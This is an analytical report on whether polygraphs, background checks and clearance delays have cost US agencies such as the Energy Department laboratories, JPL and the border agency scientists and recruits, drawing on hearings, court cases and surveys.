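At a Senate energy committee hearing on September 4, McSlarrow recommended cutting mandatory screening from as many as 20,000 people to about 4,500. Domenici, by then the committee's chairman, had learned of the change only the night before. Workers who handled nuclear materials would no longer face automatic testing unless they also had regular access to highly sensitive information. About 6,000 other people would become eligible for random tests, although the department expected to select only a small share of them each year.

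The effect on weapons designers was less clear. The department planned to screen everyone with routine access to its own Top Secret information. In *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy*, McSlarrow (2003) said this group probably numbered fewer than 1,000 and would not include all weapons scientists. Some others would enter the random pool. He also recommended a review that might reclassify certain weapons design data as Top Secret, which could have returned more designers to mandatory testing.

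McSlarrow compared a failed polygraph to an anonymous tip, which investigators follow up but do not treat as proof. He promised that the department would not deny anyone access because of a polygraph result alone, and he proposed a review board that would consult the laboratory director in difficult cases. Fienberg welcomed the cuts but doubted the comparison, because he did not think an anonymous tip would lead to a full investigation. He also pointed out that investigators had no scientific test for checking a failed polygraph, and he said that giving the person another polygraph was "simply not good enough."

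Bingaman then asked about recruitment. He suspected that the polygraph kept as many good people as spies out of the laboratories, but admitted that he had no scientific basis for saying so. McSlarrow replied that he knew of "a couple of instances" in which people had chosen other work within the nuclear weapons complex to avoid the test. He assumed that someone had also turned down a job over it, but he could not say that the workforce had become unable to do its job.

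This exchange is some of the most direct official evidence from the period. McSlarrow had just spent months discussing the polygraph with employees and laboratory directors, and a long list of resignations would have strengthened his case for cutting the program. But a deputy secretary seldom hears why an individual engineer leaves, and no senior official wants to tell the Senate that the nuclear weapons staff has become inadequate. The people he did know about had apparently moved to other jobs within the complex, so an attrition rate for the whole complex would not have included them. He also considered whether the department still had good enough people, a much easier test to pass than whether it had lost any.

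Domenici told the committee in a written statement that many employees had questioned whether they wanted to continue national security work if they had to take the tests. He did not report how many later left.

### Zelicoff's resignation

Zelicoff did leave, though not to avoid taking a test. He had practiced medicine before joining Sandia, and he wrote in *The Polygraph vs. National Security* that colleagues complained to him that examiners asked detailed questions about their health, questioned them for four hours and accused them of lying. He said employees were afraid they would lose their jobs if they appealed.

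In May 2003 Zelicoff published an article in The Washington Post calling polygraphs "worse than worthless." Within days, according to him, his supervisor suspended him without pay for insubordination. When he returned, she barred him from working on a program he had invented, through which doctors in three states reported unusual outbreaks of disease. He told his partners at the New Mexico health department about the ban, kept criticizing the polygraph in public, and was suspended again a week later. He appealed to Sandia's president, got no answer, and resigned.

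This is Zelicoff's side of an employment dispute, and Sandia's managers may have had other reasons for disciplining him. He also exaggerated at times. He said the Academies' panel believed polygraphs had no place in any federal agency, but Fienberg told the Senate that they might still have a place in testing a small number of people with the most sensitive access. If Zelicoff's account is accurate, Sandia lost an experienced scientist because of how it treated a critic of the polygraph. His case would be hard to classify in statistics on departures, because he might have stayed under the same testing rule if his managers had tolerated the article.

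### The 2005 proposal and the 2006 rule

The Department of Energy formally proposed McSlarrow's plan in January 2005. Unlike the 2003 proposal, this one addressed staffing directly. The department said it had weighed the possibility that people important to national security would "choose another type of employment" because they objected to the polygraph. It also accepted that false positives could hurt the morale of much of the workforce and deprive the country of people who would be hard to replace. These concerns probably contributed to the proposed cuts, but the department did not estimate how many people it had lost or might lose.

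Only ten individuals and groups sent written comments, about a tenth as many as in 1999, and nobody spoke at the public hearing in Washington that March. The narrower plan may have satisfied many of the earlier protesters, or they may have grown tired of repeating themselves. A hearing in Los Alamos or Livermore, where the scientists lived, was also easier to attend than one in Washington. Nine of the ten commenters opposed mandatory screening, and many warned that continued testing would badly damage morale, retention and recruitment.

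The final rule took effect on October 30, 2006, and went further than McSlarrow had proposed. Applicants for certain high-risk posts would undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, mainly a review of their security file and other information the department held, and employees in those posts would have another every five years. The evaluation would not normally include a polygraph. The department would require one in only five situations:

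- The evaluation of an applicant or employee reveals signs of hidden foreign ties that warrant a test.
- An employee is about to join work that involves another agency, and that agency requires the test for access.
- Another agency is about to receive the employee on assignment and asks for the test.
- The department selects the employee for a random evaluation.
- The department is investigating a specific incident.

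The Department of Energy continued a form of screening through random selection, which let it test people it had no reason to suspect. It defended the practice as a deterrent, citing the Academies' observation that random tests probably deter people better than predictable ones.

The department responded to the warnings about losing staff mostly on legal grounds. Officials said they could not abolish testing, whatever its effects, because Congress had ordered them to create a new polygraph program. They did not say whether they believed the commenters' claims about recruitment and retention. They explained the deeper cut by citing the practices of the intelligence agencies and the Academies' report.

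The department also kept a separate program that could help it fill jobs by letting applicants volunteer for a polygraph to get an interim Q clearance before investigators finished the full background check. Someone like the Livermore worker who left after waiting 13 months for a clearance might have willingly taken the test to start useful work a year earlier. Abolishing this option would have made the job less attractive to applicants who wanted to start quickly and did not object to the test.

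### Staffing before and after the retreat

The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 employees in 2006 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service, compared with the more than 20,000 whom the earlier policy could have covered. The larger figure counts everyone subject to testing over several years, so the difference of about nine-tenths doesn't measure the cut in annual testing. If the smaller figure covers both years combined, the department expected to carry out 1,000 to 1,250 tests a year, about as many as its examiners could carry out in 2000.

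It is unclear how much testing took place between the expansion and the retreat. At the 2003 hearing, Bingaman said the program was screening up to 20,000 people, but Fienberg wrote in his testimony that the policy had been suspended from 2001 until his committee reported. The retreat may therefore have reduced the number of people who expected a polygraph much more than the number who took one. If so, any benefit to staffing would have come mainly from easing people's worries about future testing.

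GAO's figures on employees with critical skills end in fiscal year 2003, three years before the final rule, so they cannot show whether hiring or retention improved afterward. Turnover also had little room to improve, since GAO found that it averaged just under 4 percent a year. If the polygraph had caused a tenth of those departures, a large share for a single grievance, even abolishing it would have lowered the rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. Normal variation in retirements could easily hide a change that small.

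The 2006 rule released some people from mandatory screening, while colleagues in similar jobs still had to take a polygraph because they worked with another agency. The laboratories could usefully compare departures and transfers between the two groups.

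## Vetting requirements at NASA, the border agency and the FBI, 2007 to 2026

The polygraph's effects at the weapons laboratories are hard to separate from those of the prosecutions, budget cuts and hiring boom that came at the same time. Two later cases are clearer. In 2007 NASA ordered background checks, without a polygraph, for scientists who did no secret work, and some of them left rather than submit. From 2011 a new law required US Customs and Border Protection to polygraph everyone it wanted to hire as an officer or agent, and about two-thirds failed. The NASA case is mainly evidence about existing staff leaving, and the border agency case about employers rejecting applicants. The FBI and the intelligence agencies have used polygraphs for much longer, but there is less to learn from their hiring because people who dislike the test can avoid applying.

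### A background check for scientists without secrets

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, has built and run most of America's unmanned space missions. NASA owns it, but the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) operates it and employs the staff. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered uniform identity badges for federal employees and contractors, and the Commerce Department required a basic background check for contractors with long-term access to federal sites. NASA added this requirement to Caltech's contract in January 2007. JPL managers then told employees that anyone who had not completed the check by October would lose access and face dismissal, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration et al. v. Nelson et al* (2011).

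This check was much lighter than the investigation for a security clearance. Employees listed their homes, schools, jobs and references, said whether they had used illegal drugs in the past year, and gave details of any treatment. They also signed a release that let the government collect information about them. References and former landlords received a two-page form asking for "adverse information" about the person's finances, drinking, mental stability, general behavior and "other matters." Civil servants had gone through similar checks since 1953. Kagan, West and colleagues wrote in *NASA v. Nelson*, the government's petition to the Supreme Court, that NASA considered unchecked contractors a security weakness.

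The requirement was new to the JPL scientists, some of whom had worked there for decades. JPL classed more than 97 percent of its 5,467 employees as low risk, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NASA employees continue HSPD-12 fight* (2008). Robert Nelson, an astronomer who led the opposition, said one attraction of JPL was that people could go home and tell their families exactly what they had done at work. Many at JPL had chosen an employer that did not require a background investigation, so they were probably more likely to object than the weapons scientists of 1999, who had accepted investigations when they took their jobs.

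NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, seemed prepared to lose some of them. "We will miss those folks who do not comply with the order," he told the staff in June 2007 (Guinnessy, 2007, *Probing backgrounds*). Before the deadline, Nelson said that as many as 20 percent of JPL's 5,000 employees, or about 1,000 people, had refused to fill out the forms (The Nation, *NASA Scientists Challenge Security Rules*). Nelson had a reason to give a high number, because he was handing out leaflets at the gates urging colleagues to refuse, and some of those he counted may not have got round to the paperwork.

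Twenty-eight employees had sued, arguing that the checks violated a constitutional right to privacy. A district judge turned them down on October 3, but two days later an appeals court issued an emergency injunction, hours before JPL was due to start advertising to replace employees who had not complied. It is therefore unknown how many would have given up their jobs that autumn. This chronology comes from SpaceRef's *Caltech Faulted for Unfair Labor Practices at NASA’s Jet Propulsion Laboratory*, a statement issued on the plaintiffs' behalf.

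The appeals court later held that the question about drug treatment and the open-ended form for references were both probably unconstitutional. In January 2011 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some interest in keeping personal matters private, but held that the government may ask its workers reasonable questions if the Privacy Act protects the answers from disclosure. The government did not have to prove that each question was necessary. The ruling did not require the checks, and Nelson said it was now up to NASA to carry them out or devise its own standards (Los Angeles Times' *Ruling OKs JPL background checks* (2011)). NASA went ahead with the checks.

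### How many left JPL

Most employees complied. Nelson (2012) reports in *Press Conference on NASA Data Breach*, a set of statements by the plaintiffs, that the checks on JPL staff were finished or fully under way by June 1, 2012. Nelson had left on April 28, four weeks after Dennis Byrnes, the chief engineer for flight dynamics, retired.

The only published total comes from Lindorff (2012), who wrote in *Security Obsession Drives 100 Scientists from NASA* that some 100 veteran scientists had quit or retired early rather than submit to the vetting. Lindorff gave no source for the number, which may be a campaigner's estimate. The article also wrongly describes the requirement as vetting for a "high security clearance." It names four people who left: Nelson, Byrnes, the scientist Amanda Hendrix, and Susan Foster, a science writer who had worked at JPL for 44 years. These four cases are well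 supported, since Lindorff quotes or describes each person's reasons.

Even if it is right, 100 people would be less than 2 percent of the staff and a tenth of the 1,000 who, by Nelson's account, had refused the forms in 2007. The comparison is rough because some of the refusers would have left anyway over those five years. NASA also softened the process, and by 2012 it had stopped asking about sexual history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JPL employees demand probe of NASA’s data security measures* (2012). Still, the case is rare because the same workforce first refused and then had to choose between complying and leaving, and far fewer people seem to have left than had refused.

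The 28 plaintiffs are the best group to follow because the court papers name them and they objected strongly enough to sue. At least three (Nelson, Byrnes and Foster) left over the checks. A fourth, the Mars rover driver Scott Maxwell, moved to a large technology company, but the plaintiffs' statement does not say that the checks were the reason. Others stayed, including Larry D'Addario, who was still a senior engineer at JPL in 2013, and Josette Bellan, a senior research scientist. Bellan wrote on her form that she was completing it under duress. After it was rejected, she resubmitted it with the comment section blank. She would count as retained in an attrition rate, though she still considered the checks a threat to her privacy.

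Byrnes retired early at 68, a kind of departure that is hard to see in attrition figures. He told Lindorff that he would otherwise have stayed for several more years. Caltech had also formally reprimanded him and four other plaintiffs in 2011 for using JPL's email system to discuss the ruling. A labor judge found the reprimands unlawful in 2013. Like Zelicoff at Sandia, Byrnes might have left partly because of how his managers responded to his criticism.

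NASA kept access to some of the expertise that JPL lost. Nelson and Hendrix both moved to the Planetary Science Institute, a research organization in Arizona, and Nelson remained on the Cassini mission to Saturn after leaving JPL. Weapons designers who leave Los Alamos have no similar place to continue their work.

There is much less evidence about recruitment. Cozette Hart, JPL's human resources director, testified that she was not worried, because more than 10,000 people had responded to fewer than 600 job listings in 2006. NASA had not yet added the requirement to Caltech's contract, so these figures show that JPL was popular but not how applicants reacted to the checks. Nelson replied that JPL had to recruit scientists and engineers from the top tenth of their fields. Having about 17 applicants for each post would not help much if the candidates JPL most wanted went elsewhere.

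Contractors doing similar unclassified work for the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation did not have to undergo comparable checks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Govt Petitions Supreme Court on Background Investigations*. They were a good comparison group for JPL, but nobody seems to have published attrition figures comparing the two.

The plaintiffs had also warned that the government would fail to protect the information it collected. On October 31, 2012, a thief stole a NASA laptop from a parked car in Washington. It held unencrypted personal information on up to 10,000 people, including home addresses and Social Security numbers. The Supreme Court had relied on legal safeguards against disclosure. The theft gave later recruits a reason to doubt those safeguards, whether or not they objected to the questions.

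### The border agency's polygraph

The Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010, which took effect in early 2011, required the border agency to polygraph applicants. The agency was already testing some of them. At a Senate hearing in 2010, its head of internal affairs, James Tomsheck, said about 60 percent of candidates failed and were turned away, some of whom officials believed had ties to criminal organizations (*Customs and Border Protection Polygraph Failure Rate Pegged at 60%*). He had 31 examiners and needed 50 more to test every new hire.

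The border agency's failure rate cannot be used to predict how many physicists would fail a counterintelligence test. Its applicants were people who wanted to inspect travelers, patrol the border or operate its aircraft and boats, not scientists. Its test also covered more than the Energy Department's. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) described it as a way to find "suitability" problems as well as national security ones, so an applicant could fail over past conduct unrelated to espionage. The Energy Department, which asked narrower questions, had tested almost 1,500 people by late 2000 without failing any.

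By early 2017, when the Associated Press investigated, the border agency's failure rate was about 65 percent, according to its commissioner, Gil Kerlikowske. The AP asked police forces in the ten largest US cities, departments along the Mexican border and other law enforcement agencies for two years of data. The Durango Herald reported that only eight supplied it, and that their average failure rate was 28 percent. The Drug Enforcement Administration failed 36 percent of applicants. Tomsheck put the failure rates at the FBI and the Secret Service below 35 percent.

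The gap could mean that the border agency attracted worse applicants or that its examiners were harsher. The failure rates alone cannot show which, but there is some evidence for each. Longmire, summarizing an inspector general's report, wrote that over four years the agency had polygraphed about 2,300 applicants it should already have known were unqualified. Many of them would presumably have been turned away without a polygraph. In Fox News' *Border Patrol applicants say aggressive humiliating polygraphs blocked joining understaffed agency*, however, one applicant said he had failed polygraphs for both the Secret Service and the border agency but passed one for the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. If his account is right, the result depended partly on the agency. The border agency was also recruiting pilots, who are closer to the scarce specialists that a laboratory needs. One experienced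 pilot candidate failed after two sessions lasting eight hours in total.

The agency had about 2,000 unfilled jobs at the time. *Polygraph Screening Prevents U.S. Customs and Border Protection from Meeting Hiring Goals* quotes an Associated Press report that called the polygraph a big reason for the vacancies. That is plausible, but the polygraph was only one of about a dozen hiring steps. Nearly half of applicants failed the entrance exam, according to an audit covered in AZPM's *Nearly half of border agency applicants failed entrance exam*. The process also included a medical exam, a fitness test and a background investigation, and took about a year.

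GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024) reports that in fiscal years 2013 to 2017, 1.1 percent of applicants for Border Patrol agent jobs, or 11 out of every 1,000, eventually started work. Suppose a quarter of those who took the polygraph passed. If the agency had dropped the test and the other steps had kept rejecting people at the same rates, it would have hired four times as many, or 44 out of every 1,000. That would have filled many vacancies, but the other 956 would still not have been hired, for other reasons.

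### What happened when the test became easier to pass

After 2018 the agency relaxed its limits on past marijuana use, which had caused some applicants to fail, and exempted others from the polygraph. The pass rate rose from 25 percent to 40 percent, according to FedManager's *CBP Still Not Meeting Hiring Goals Despite Changes*. Relaxing the marijuana limits can lower the failure rate without making the instrument or the examiners more accurate, because some answers no longer disqualify applicants.

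| Post | Hired per 1,000 applicants, 2013–2017 | Hired per 1,000 applicants, 2018–early 2024 | Average days to hire, 2015–2017 | Average days to hire, 2018–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers at ports of entry | 19 | 25 | 360 | 578 |
| Border Patrol agents | 11 | 18 | 403 | 316 |
| Air and marine agents | 10 | 40 | Not tracked | 288 |

If nothing else had changed, a rise in the pass rate from 25 to 40 percent would have increased hires per applicant by 60 percent. The actual increase for Border Patrol agents was 64 percent. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the agency also moved some steps online and let applicants complete several at once. Hires per applicant rose by only about a third for officers at ports of entry and quadrupled for air and marine agents. The polygraph changes probably helped in all three groups, but how much they helped is unclear from these figures.

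The average wait for applicants to become officers at ports of entry grew by seven months because of a backlog, yet a larger share of them started work. This result is more surprising, because a longer wait should have made more people give up. Either few did, or the easier rules more than offset the withdrawals.

None of this measures deterrence, since everyone who failed had been willing to take the test. The number of applications is a better guide, and it does not suggest that the polygraph deterred many people. Applications more than tripled between fiscal years 2013 and 2017, while most people who took the test were failing it, according to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2018). The agency had set up a central recruiting office and was attending more recruitment events, which could have hidden some deterrence. Applications then generally fell from 2018 to 2022, although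 the test was becoming easier to pass. Officials blamed the decline on the pandemic, poor services in remote postings and negative views of law enforcement, among other things.

The agency still missed its staffing targets. In recent years more Border Patrol agents and pilots left than it hired, even though attrition was generally below the federal average of 6 percent. The agency had trouble replacing them because it rejected so many applicants or lost them during the hiring process.

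### The FBI and the government's cyber staff

About 30 federal agencies with law enforcement or national security missions use the polygraph, according to GAO. The FBI is one of them, and it may turn away up to 35 percent of the people it tests, based on the failure rate Tomsheck gave. That figure covers applicants in general, so it does not show whether computer specialists fail more often than would-be field agents, or how many specialists see the rules and never apply.

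In June 2026 the FBI lowered some of its standards for agents and other personnel, according to CBS News' *At the FBI, a history of hiring prostitutes or stealing from employer*. For instance, past encounters with prostitutes no longer disqualify every applicant automatically, and officials can consider the circumstances (Scripps News' *FBI to consider some applicants with history of prostitution* (2026)). As with marijuana at the border agency, this discretion will reduce rejections if officials use it. It is unlikely to attract a programmer who objects to answering such questions at all.

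Delay may be a bigger obstacle for technical recruits. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). All were still in the process, so CISA had not yet lost any of them. CISA was also trying to rebuild after large staff cuts in 2025, and some candidates may have worried more about job security than about the clearance.

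The same cuts make it hard to judge how the government's wider use of polygraphs since 2025 has affected retention. That year the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA and the border agency, polygraphed employees to find the sources of leaks, and the Pentagon drafted plans for random testing. A test about a particular leak is closer to a specific-incident test than to screening, but it may feel much like screening to an employee who has done nothing wrong. Some people probably left because of the testing. But thousands of federal employees were also taking buyouts, being laid off or leaving over other policies, so a rise in departures would not show that polygraphs caused it.

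### Why polygraph agencies can still hire mathematicians

The National Security Agency polygraphs its applicants and is one of the country's largest employers of mathematicians. The CIA also finds engineers who will take the test. This is good evidence that many technically trained people tolerate the polygraph, but it doesn't rule out that a large minority would refuse it, because those people would work elsewhere and never apply.

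Suppose that 1,000 mathematicians finish their doctorates in a year and 300 of them would never take a polygraph. An agency that needs 50 can fill every post from the other 700, and its hiring figures will show no problem. But if it wanted the 50 best, and talent were unrelated to willingness to take a polygraph, it would lose about 15 of them.

The employer's share of the field also matters. If every employer of mathematicians adopted the polygraph and together they wanted 900 of the 1,000, 200 posts would stay empty unless some of the 300 unwilling candidates changed their minds. Some probably would, as Bellan did at JPL, because refusing would mean leaving the profession. Others might take jobs abroad or in another field. The agencies' experience cannot show how many would do each, because mathematicians who object to the polygraph have always had other places to work.

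## Surveys of researchers and job applicants, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, researchers and recruiting firms have surveyed young adults about drug rules, prospective applicants about mental health, students about clearance delays, and Chinese-origin professors about federal investigations. Large minorities, and sometimes majorities, reported fears or objections. Hardly any of the surveys tracked what respondents did afterward, and no published survey seems to have asked scientists or engineers specifically whether a polygraph would stop them from taking a job or make them leave one.

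### Young adults and the marijuana rules

The survey that came closest to covering polygraphs was mainly about marijuana. In February 2023, ClearanceJobs and the Intelligence and National Security Foundation, the charitable arm of an alliance that promotes intelligence careers, surveyed 905 US citizens aged 18 to 30. *(Uncleared) and Confused*, their paper on the survey, reports that respondents came from a commercial survey panel, lived or studied in one of six states or Washington, D.C., and had at least a high school diploma.

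The sponsors asked whether people had decided not to apply for a job requiring a clearance, or had withdrawn an application, because of the government's marijuana policy. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Twenty percent had decided not to apply, 10 percent had withdrawn, and 71 percent had done neither. INSA's announcement, *New INSF and ClearanceJobs Paper* (2023), adds the first two figures and reports that 30 percent had avoided applying or withdrawn. Since 71 percent had done neither, the share is closer to 29 percent of everyone surveyed, including people with no interest in cleared work.

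The "one in four" in the headline of Marijuana Moment's *One In Four Young Adults Say Federal Marijuana Employment Policies Prevent Them* comes from a different question, about future behavior. After learning the policy, 25 percent said it would prevent them from seeking a job that required a clearance. The first question is more useful because it concerns past behavior, but the answers still depend on people's memories and their own explanations of their motives.

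Some of the answers are hard to believe. If 10 percent had withdrawn an application, at least one young adult in ten had applied for a cleared job, which seems high even in places with many defense employers. Only 40 percent of respondents had used marijuana in the past year. If everyone who had declined to apply or had withdrawn was a recent user, the marijuana policy had deterred nearly three-quarters of recent users. Yet 37 percent of all respondents thought that marijuana use had no effect on eligibility. Some people may have said the policy deterred them because they disliked it, or because it was one of several reasons they lost interest in a job.

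Others probably gave up needlessly because they misunderstood the rules on marijuana. Under the government's guidance, past use is one factor among many, but applicants should stop once they sign the clearance form, and people who hold a clearance may not use it at all. Only 4 percent of respondents correctly identified the rules for both groups, and 16 percent thought that any use meant automatic rejection. Better information might bring back some of these people without changing the rules, but it would have less effect on the 18 percent who said they would not give up marijuana to improve their chances of a clearance.

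ClearanceJobs and INSF also asked, "Would any of these requirements prevent you from applying for a job?" Forty-six percent of respondents said none would. Having to report drug or alcohol use would deter 21 percent. A polygraph, a background investigation, reporting mental health struggles, reporting foreign relatives, and waiting for the clearance before starting work would each deter between 9 and 20 percent.

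A substantial minority of the young people surveyed objected to the polygraph, but most did not think it would stop them from applying. An article by ClearanceJobs emphasized that reporting marijuana use ranked above taking a polygraph. That ranking is less important, because the top few answers were close together and the survey's margin of error is about three percentage points.

Applying that result to physicists would be risky. Only 37 percent of the respondents who had studied for a degree did so in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the sponsors did not publish that group's answers separately. The sponsors reported that demographic differences mostly had little effect on the results. Even so, a 20-year-old who has never looked for a job requiring a security clearance may picture a polygraph differently from a scientist who has read the National Academies' review. The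 question also did not specify whether the examiner would ask only about espionage or also about private life.

ClearanceJobs, one of the survey's sponsors, sells recruiting services to employers that need cleared staff and advertises them on the last page of the survey report. A shortage of young recruits helps to sell those services. This does not make the answers false, and the sponsors, to their credit, published the wording of their questions. But they focused their announcement on the people whom the policy put off, although about seven in ten respondents had neither avoided nor abandoned an application because of it.

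### Fear of disclosing mental health treatment

Leidos, a large defense and technology company that employs many cleared workers, studied mental health stigma in the security clearance process. It surveyed 300 prospective applicants online between March 31 and April 13, 2023, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Releases Study on Mental Health Stigma, Mistrust in Security Clearance Process*. Its researchers also interviewed 16 current and former clearance holders, from junior staff to executives, according to FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process*.

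The survey covered Americans aged 18 to 45 who were interested in applying for a cleared job within three years. According to Leidos's own account in Defense One, *Get mental health stigmas out of the clearance process* (2023), 48 percent believed that a current mental health problem would hurt their chances, and 46 percent thought the same about past work for a foreign government. Fifteen percent said they had avoided treatment because they worried about having to report it.

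Applicants' fear that seeking mental health care will cause them to lose or be denied a clearance seems much greater than the risk. Military health officials examined 1,165 denied or revoked clearances and found that none of the decisions was based solely on seeking such care (Health.mil's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances* (2024)). Treatment may still have counted against people who also had debts or a drug problem, and the figures leave out applicants who withdrew before a decision. Even so, an applicant who skips therapy to protect a future clearance is probably making a mistake.

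Most applicants were willing to talk about their health. In the Leidos survey, 81 percent of those who had sought treatment were comfortable disclosing it, according to FEDagent. Federal News Network reports 92 percent for applicants in general and adds that 63 percent were very or somewhat concerned about how their history might affect the investigation. Many people, then, would answer the question but did not trust the government to interpret their answer fairly. The weapons scientists of 1999 had a similar worry about false positives, and a shorter list of questions would only partly have addressed either concern.

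Leidos surveyed only people who already wanted a cleared job, so it could not measure how many others had ruled one out. The 15 percent who had avoided treatment still planned to apply, so vetting had affected their health care but had not, so far, lost the government any recruits among them. An employer could not detect this harm from applications alone.

### Objecting to the questions and tiring of the wait

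Most of these surveys do not separate people who object to vetting from people who would accept it if it were faster. Work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institution in Washington, distinguishes them better, although more in its interviews than in its numbers. *The Future of Civilians in National Security* (Kuzminski, Grogan and Pouchet, 2023) reported on 18 online focus groups with 59 participants and a survey of 261 people, all conducted in February and March 2022. The Hewlett Foundation, a charity, paid for the work.

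CNAS recruited student and professional volunteers by contacting universities, professional associations and government alumni, and by advertising on social media. Nearly all were college educated, and many had other career options. CNAS acknowledged that people who chose to take part were likely to be interested in government work. People stuck in the clearance process also had more reason to respond than those who had decided years earlier never to undergo a background investigation. The percentages therefore can't be generalized to all potential recruits.

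CNAS asked people to choose between a government job they cared about and a private job doing similar work at twice the salary. Half of the 122 who answered chose the government job. Some focus group members who preferred the private job said that pay alone had not decided it. They considered that a clearance might take years, or they expected a private employer to make decisions faster. Because the survey answers don't show these reasons, an analyst relying on them alone might recommend higher pay for people who wanted to start sooner.

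The harm from clearance delays was clearest among students and recent graduates. One student accepted a summer internship almost a year ahead and rented housing in Washington, but the clearance did not arrive in time and the student was still bound by the lease. Other students lost internship offers after waiting nearly eight months. Some graduates with large student loans took private jobs because they could not afford to wait.

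Focus group members repeatedly brought up the children of immigrants, although Kuzminski and colleagues had not asked specifically about them. One participant, whose parents had immigrated to the United States, missed his grandparents' funeral during the review because he feared that traveling to it would raise suspicion. Another participant with foreign relatives described the process as "adjudicating your personal relationships" and had almost gone into the private sector because of it.

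Delay and intrusion can also make each other worse. The man who missed the funeral was worried about how investigators would view foreign travel, and he had to keep worrying until they finished. A one-month review would have restricted his life much less than an eight-month one, even with identical questions. Faster processing would therefore help some people who object to the intrusion, though someone unwilling to report foreign friends would still refuse.

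The government also created some of the foreign ties that later worried its investigators. Kuzminski and colleagues estimated that it spent about $25.6 million in fiscal 2022 on three programs that send Americans abroad, two of them specifically to learn languages important to national security. Former participants found that friendships they had made in countries such as China, Russia or Jordan counted against them in the clearance process. The same could easily happen to scientists, because the international work that makes them good recruits also gives many of them foreign colleagues and co-authors.

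In the CNAS report, mid-career professionals who had given up on the federal hiring process said the decision had turned out to be permanent because they had since taken on mortgages or rents that a government salary would not cover. The government could therefore permanently lose a specialist over a six-month delay at age 25, although the hiring agency would record only one withdrawn candidate. A survey of current applicants would not capture this loss.

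The CNAS survey included a question on whether people found the clearance process straightforward, were unsure about it but felt able to manage, or found it confusing or intimidating. Kuzminski and colleagues did not publish the answers. The answers would not have measured refusal, because a person could find the process clear and still object to it. None of the questions they published mentions a polygraph.

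RAND has published two studies of how applicants experience vetting, but neither reports a survey of applicants. In *National Security Employment*, Stebbins, Girven and Ryan (2023) set out a framework for improving the process, from a person's first interest in a job to retention after hiring. They expected private employers to remain faster and more flexible about location for the foreseeable future. They also recommended that the government start collecting data on candidates' experience at every stage, which could show how many withdraw during the wait and at what point.

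Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, interviewed officials and others involved in vetting, attended listening sessions with industry, and examined government and company websites. They found that official information was often hard to find, unclear or inconsistent, and that applicants had little ability to track their progress. People in the CNAS accounts had also received conflicting advice about what to report. The two studies are good evidence that the process confuses people, but neither estimates how many give up because of it.

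### How long the wait is now

Initial Top Secret clearances in the defense industry averaged 243 days in the most recent of several figures, which are easy to misread as a simple trend.

| Period | What the figure covers | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of fiscal 2019 | Initial clearances | 422 days | 234 days | Kuzminski and colleagues |
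| Fourth quarter of fiscal 2021 | Initial clearances | 170 days | 79 days | Kuzminski and colleagues |
| First quarter of fiscal 2026 | Industry applicants, fastest 90 percent of cases | 227 days | 156 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Reported in May 2026 | Government figures by risk level | 220 days | 109 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Third quarter of fiscal 2026 | Industry applicants, average of all cases | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |

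The figures for early 2026 come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), and those by risk level come from its *Customer Experience Takes Central Stage in Security Clearance Reform* (2026). Between the first and third quarters, the agency that runs most investigations stopped excluding the slowest tenth of cases. As ClearanceJobs warned, this change explains part of the apparent increase from 227 to 243 days. The wait is still much shorter than in 2019, but it seems to be longer than when CNAS held its focus groups, so the participants' complaints are not out of date.

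Delays may get longer. The Performance Accountability Council reports that pending investigations rose from a low of 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter. In the industry cases, adjudication now takes longer than investigation, so hiring more investigators would shorten only part of the wait.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* tells applicants to expect the whole process after a conditional job offer to take 9 to 12 months on average. At some agencies, this includes a polygraph and a medical or psychological evaluation. The agencies do not say how much time the polygraph adds. None of these figures is specifically for the Energy Department's Q clearance, so they are only a rough guide to what a recruit at Los Alamos would face.

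Many recruits can start earlier on a preliminary decision. The government wants to make that decision within 45 days for most high-risk posts by the end of fiscal 2028. But a recruit who starts early without access to classified information may have little useful work. A computer scientist with an offer from a technology company might find months waiting in an unclassified office almost as discouraging as months without a job.

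### What cleared workers want to change

People who already hold clearances complain more often about stability and pay than about clearances or polygraphs. In its annual pay survey, ClearanceJobs asks them an open-ended question about the one thing they would like to see change in the national security workforce. Nearly 9,000 people replied to a recent survey. More than 1,100 mentioned stability, such as delayed contracts and uncertain funding, more than 850 mentioned pay, and about 600, or 7 percent, mentioned clearances or polygraphs.

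Many in that group wanted to move their clearance more quickly from one contract to another, while others wanted fewer polygraphs or more consistent ones. ClearanceJobs did not count these complaints separately, so the share who mentioned the polygraph must be below 7 percent and could be far below it.

An open question like this is useful for learning what comes to mind first. It is much less useful for finding everyone with an objection, because each person was asked for only one change. A worker who hates the polygraph but has not had a raise in three years would probably write about the raise. The survey also missed anyone driven away by vetting, since the respondents had accepted it and stayed in cleared work.

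These replies suggest that most current staff would not ask first for a change in polygraph policy. The policy could still strongly affect a smaller group, such as weapons designers, whose answers would not stand out among 9,000.

### Do unpopular tests make applicants withdraw?

Psychologists who study hiring have much more data on how people react to different selection methods, though very little of it concerns security vetting. *Applicant Reactions to Selection Procedures* (Hausknecht, Day and Thomas, 2004) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results to estimate an overall pattern. It combined 86 samples with almost 49,000 participants. People rated interviews and samples of the actual work most favorably. Honesty tests ranked near the bottom, with little or nothing below them except graphology, the practice of judging character from handwriting.

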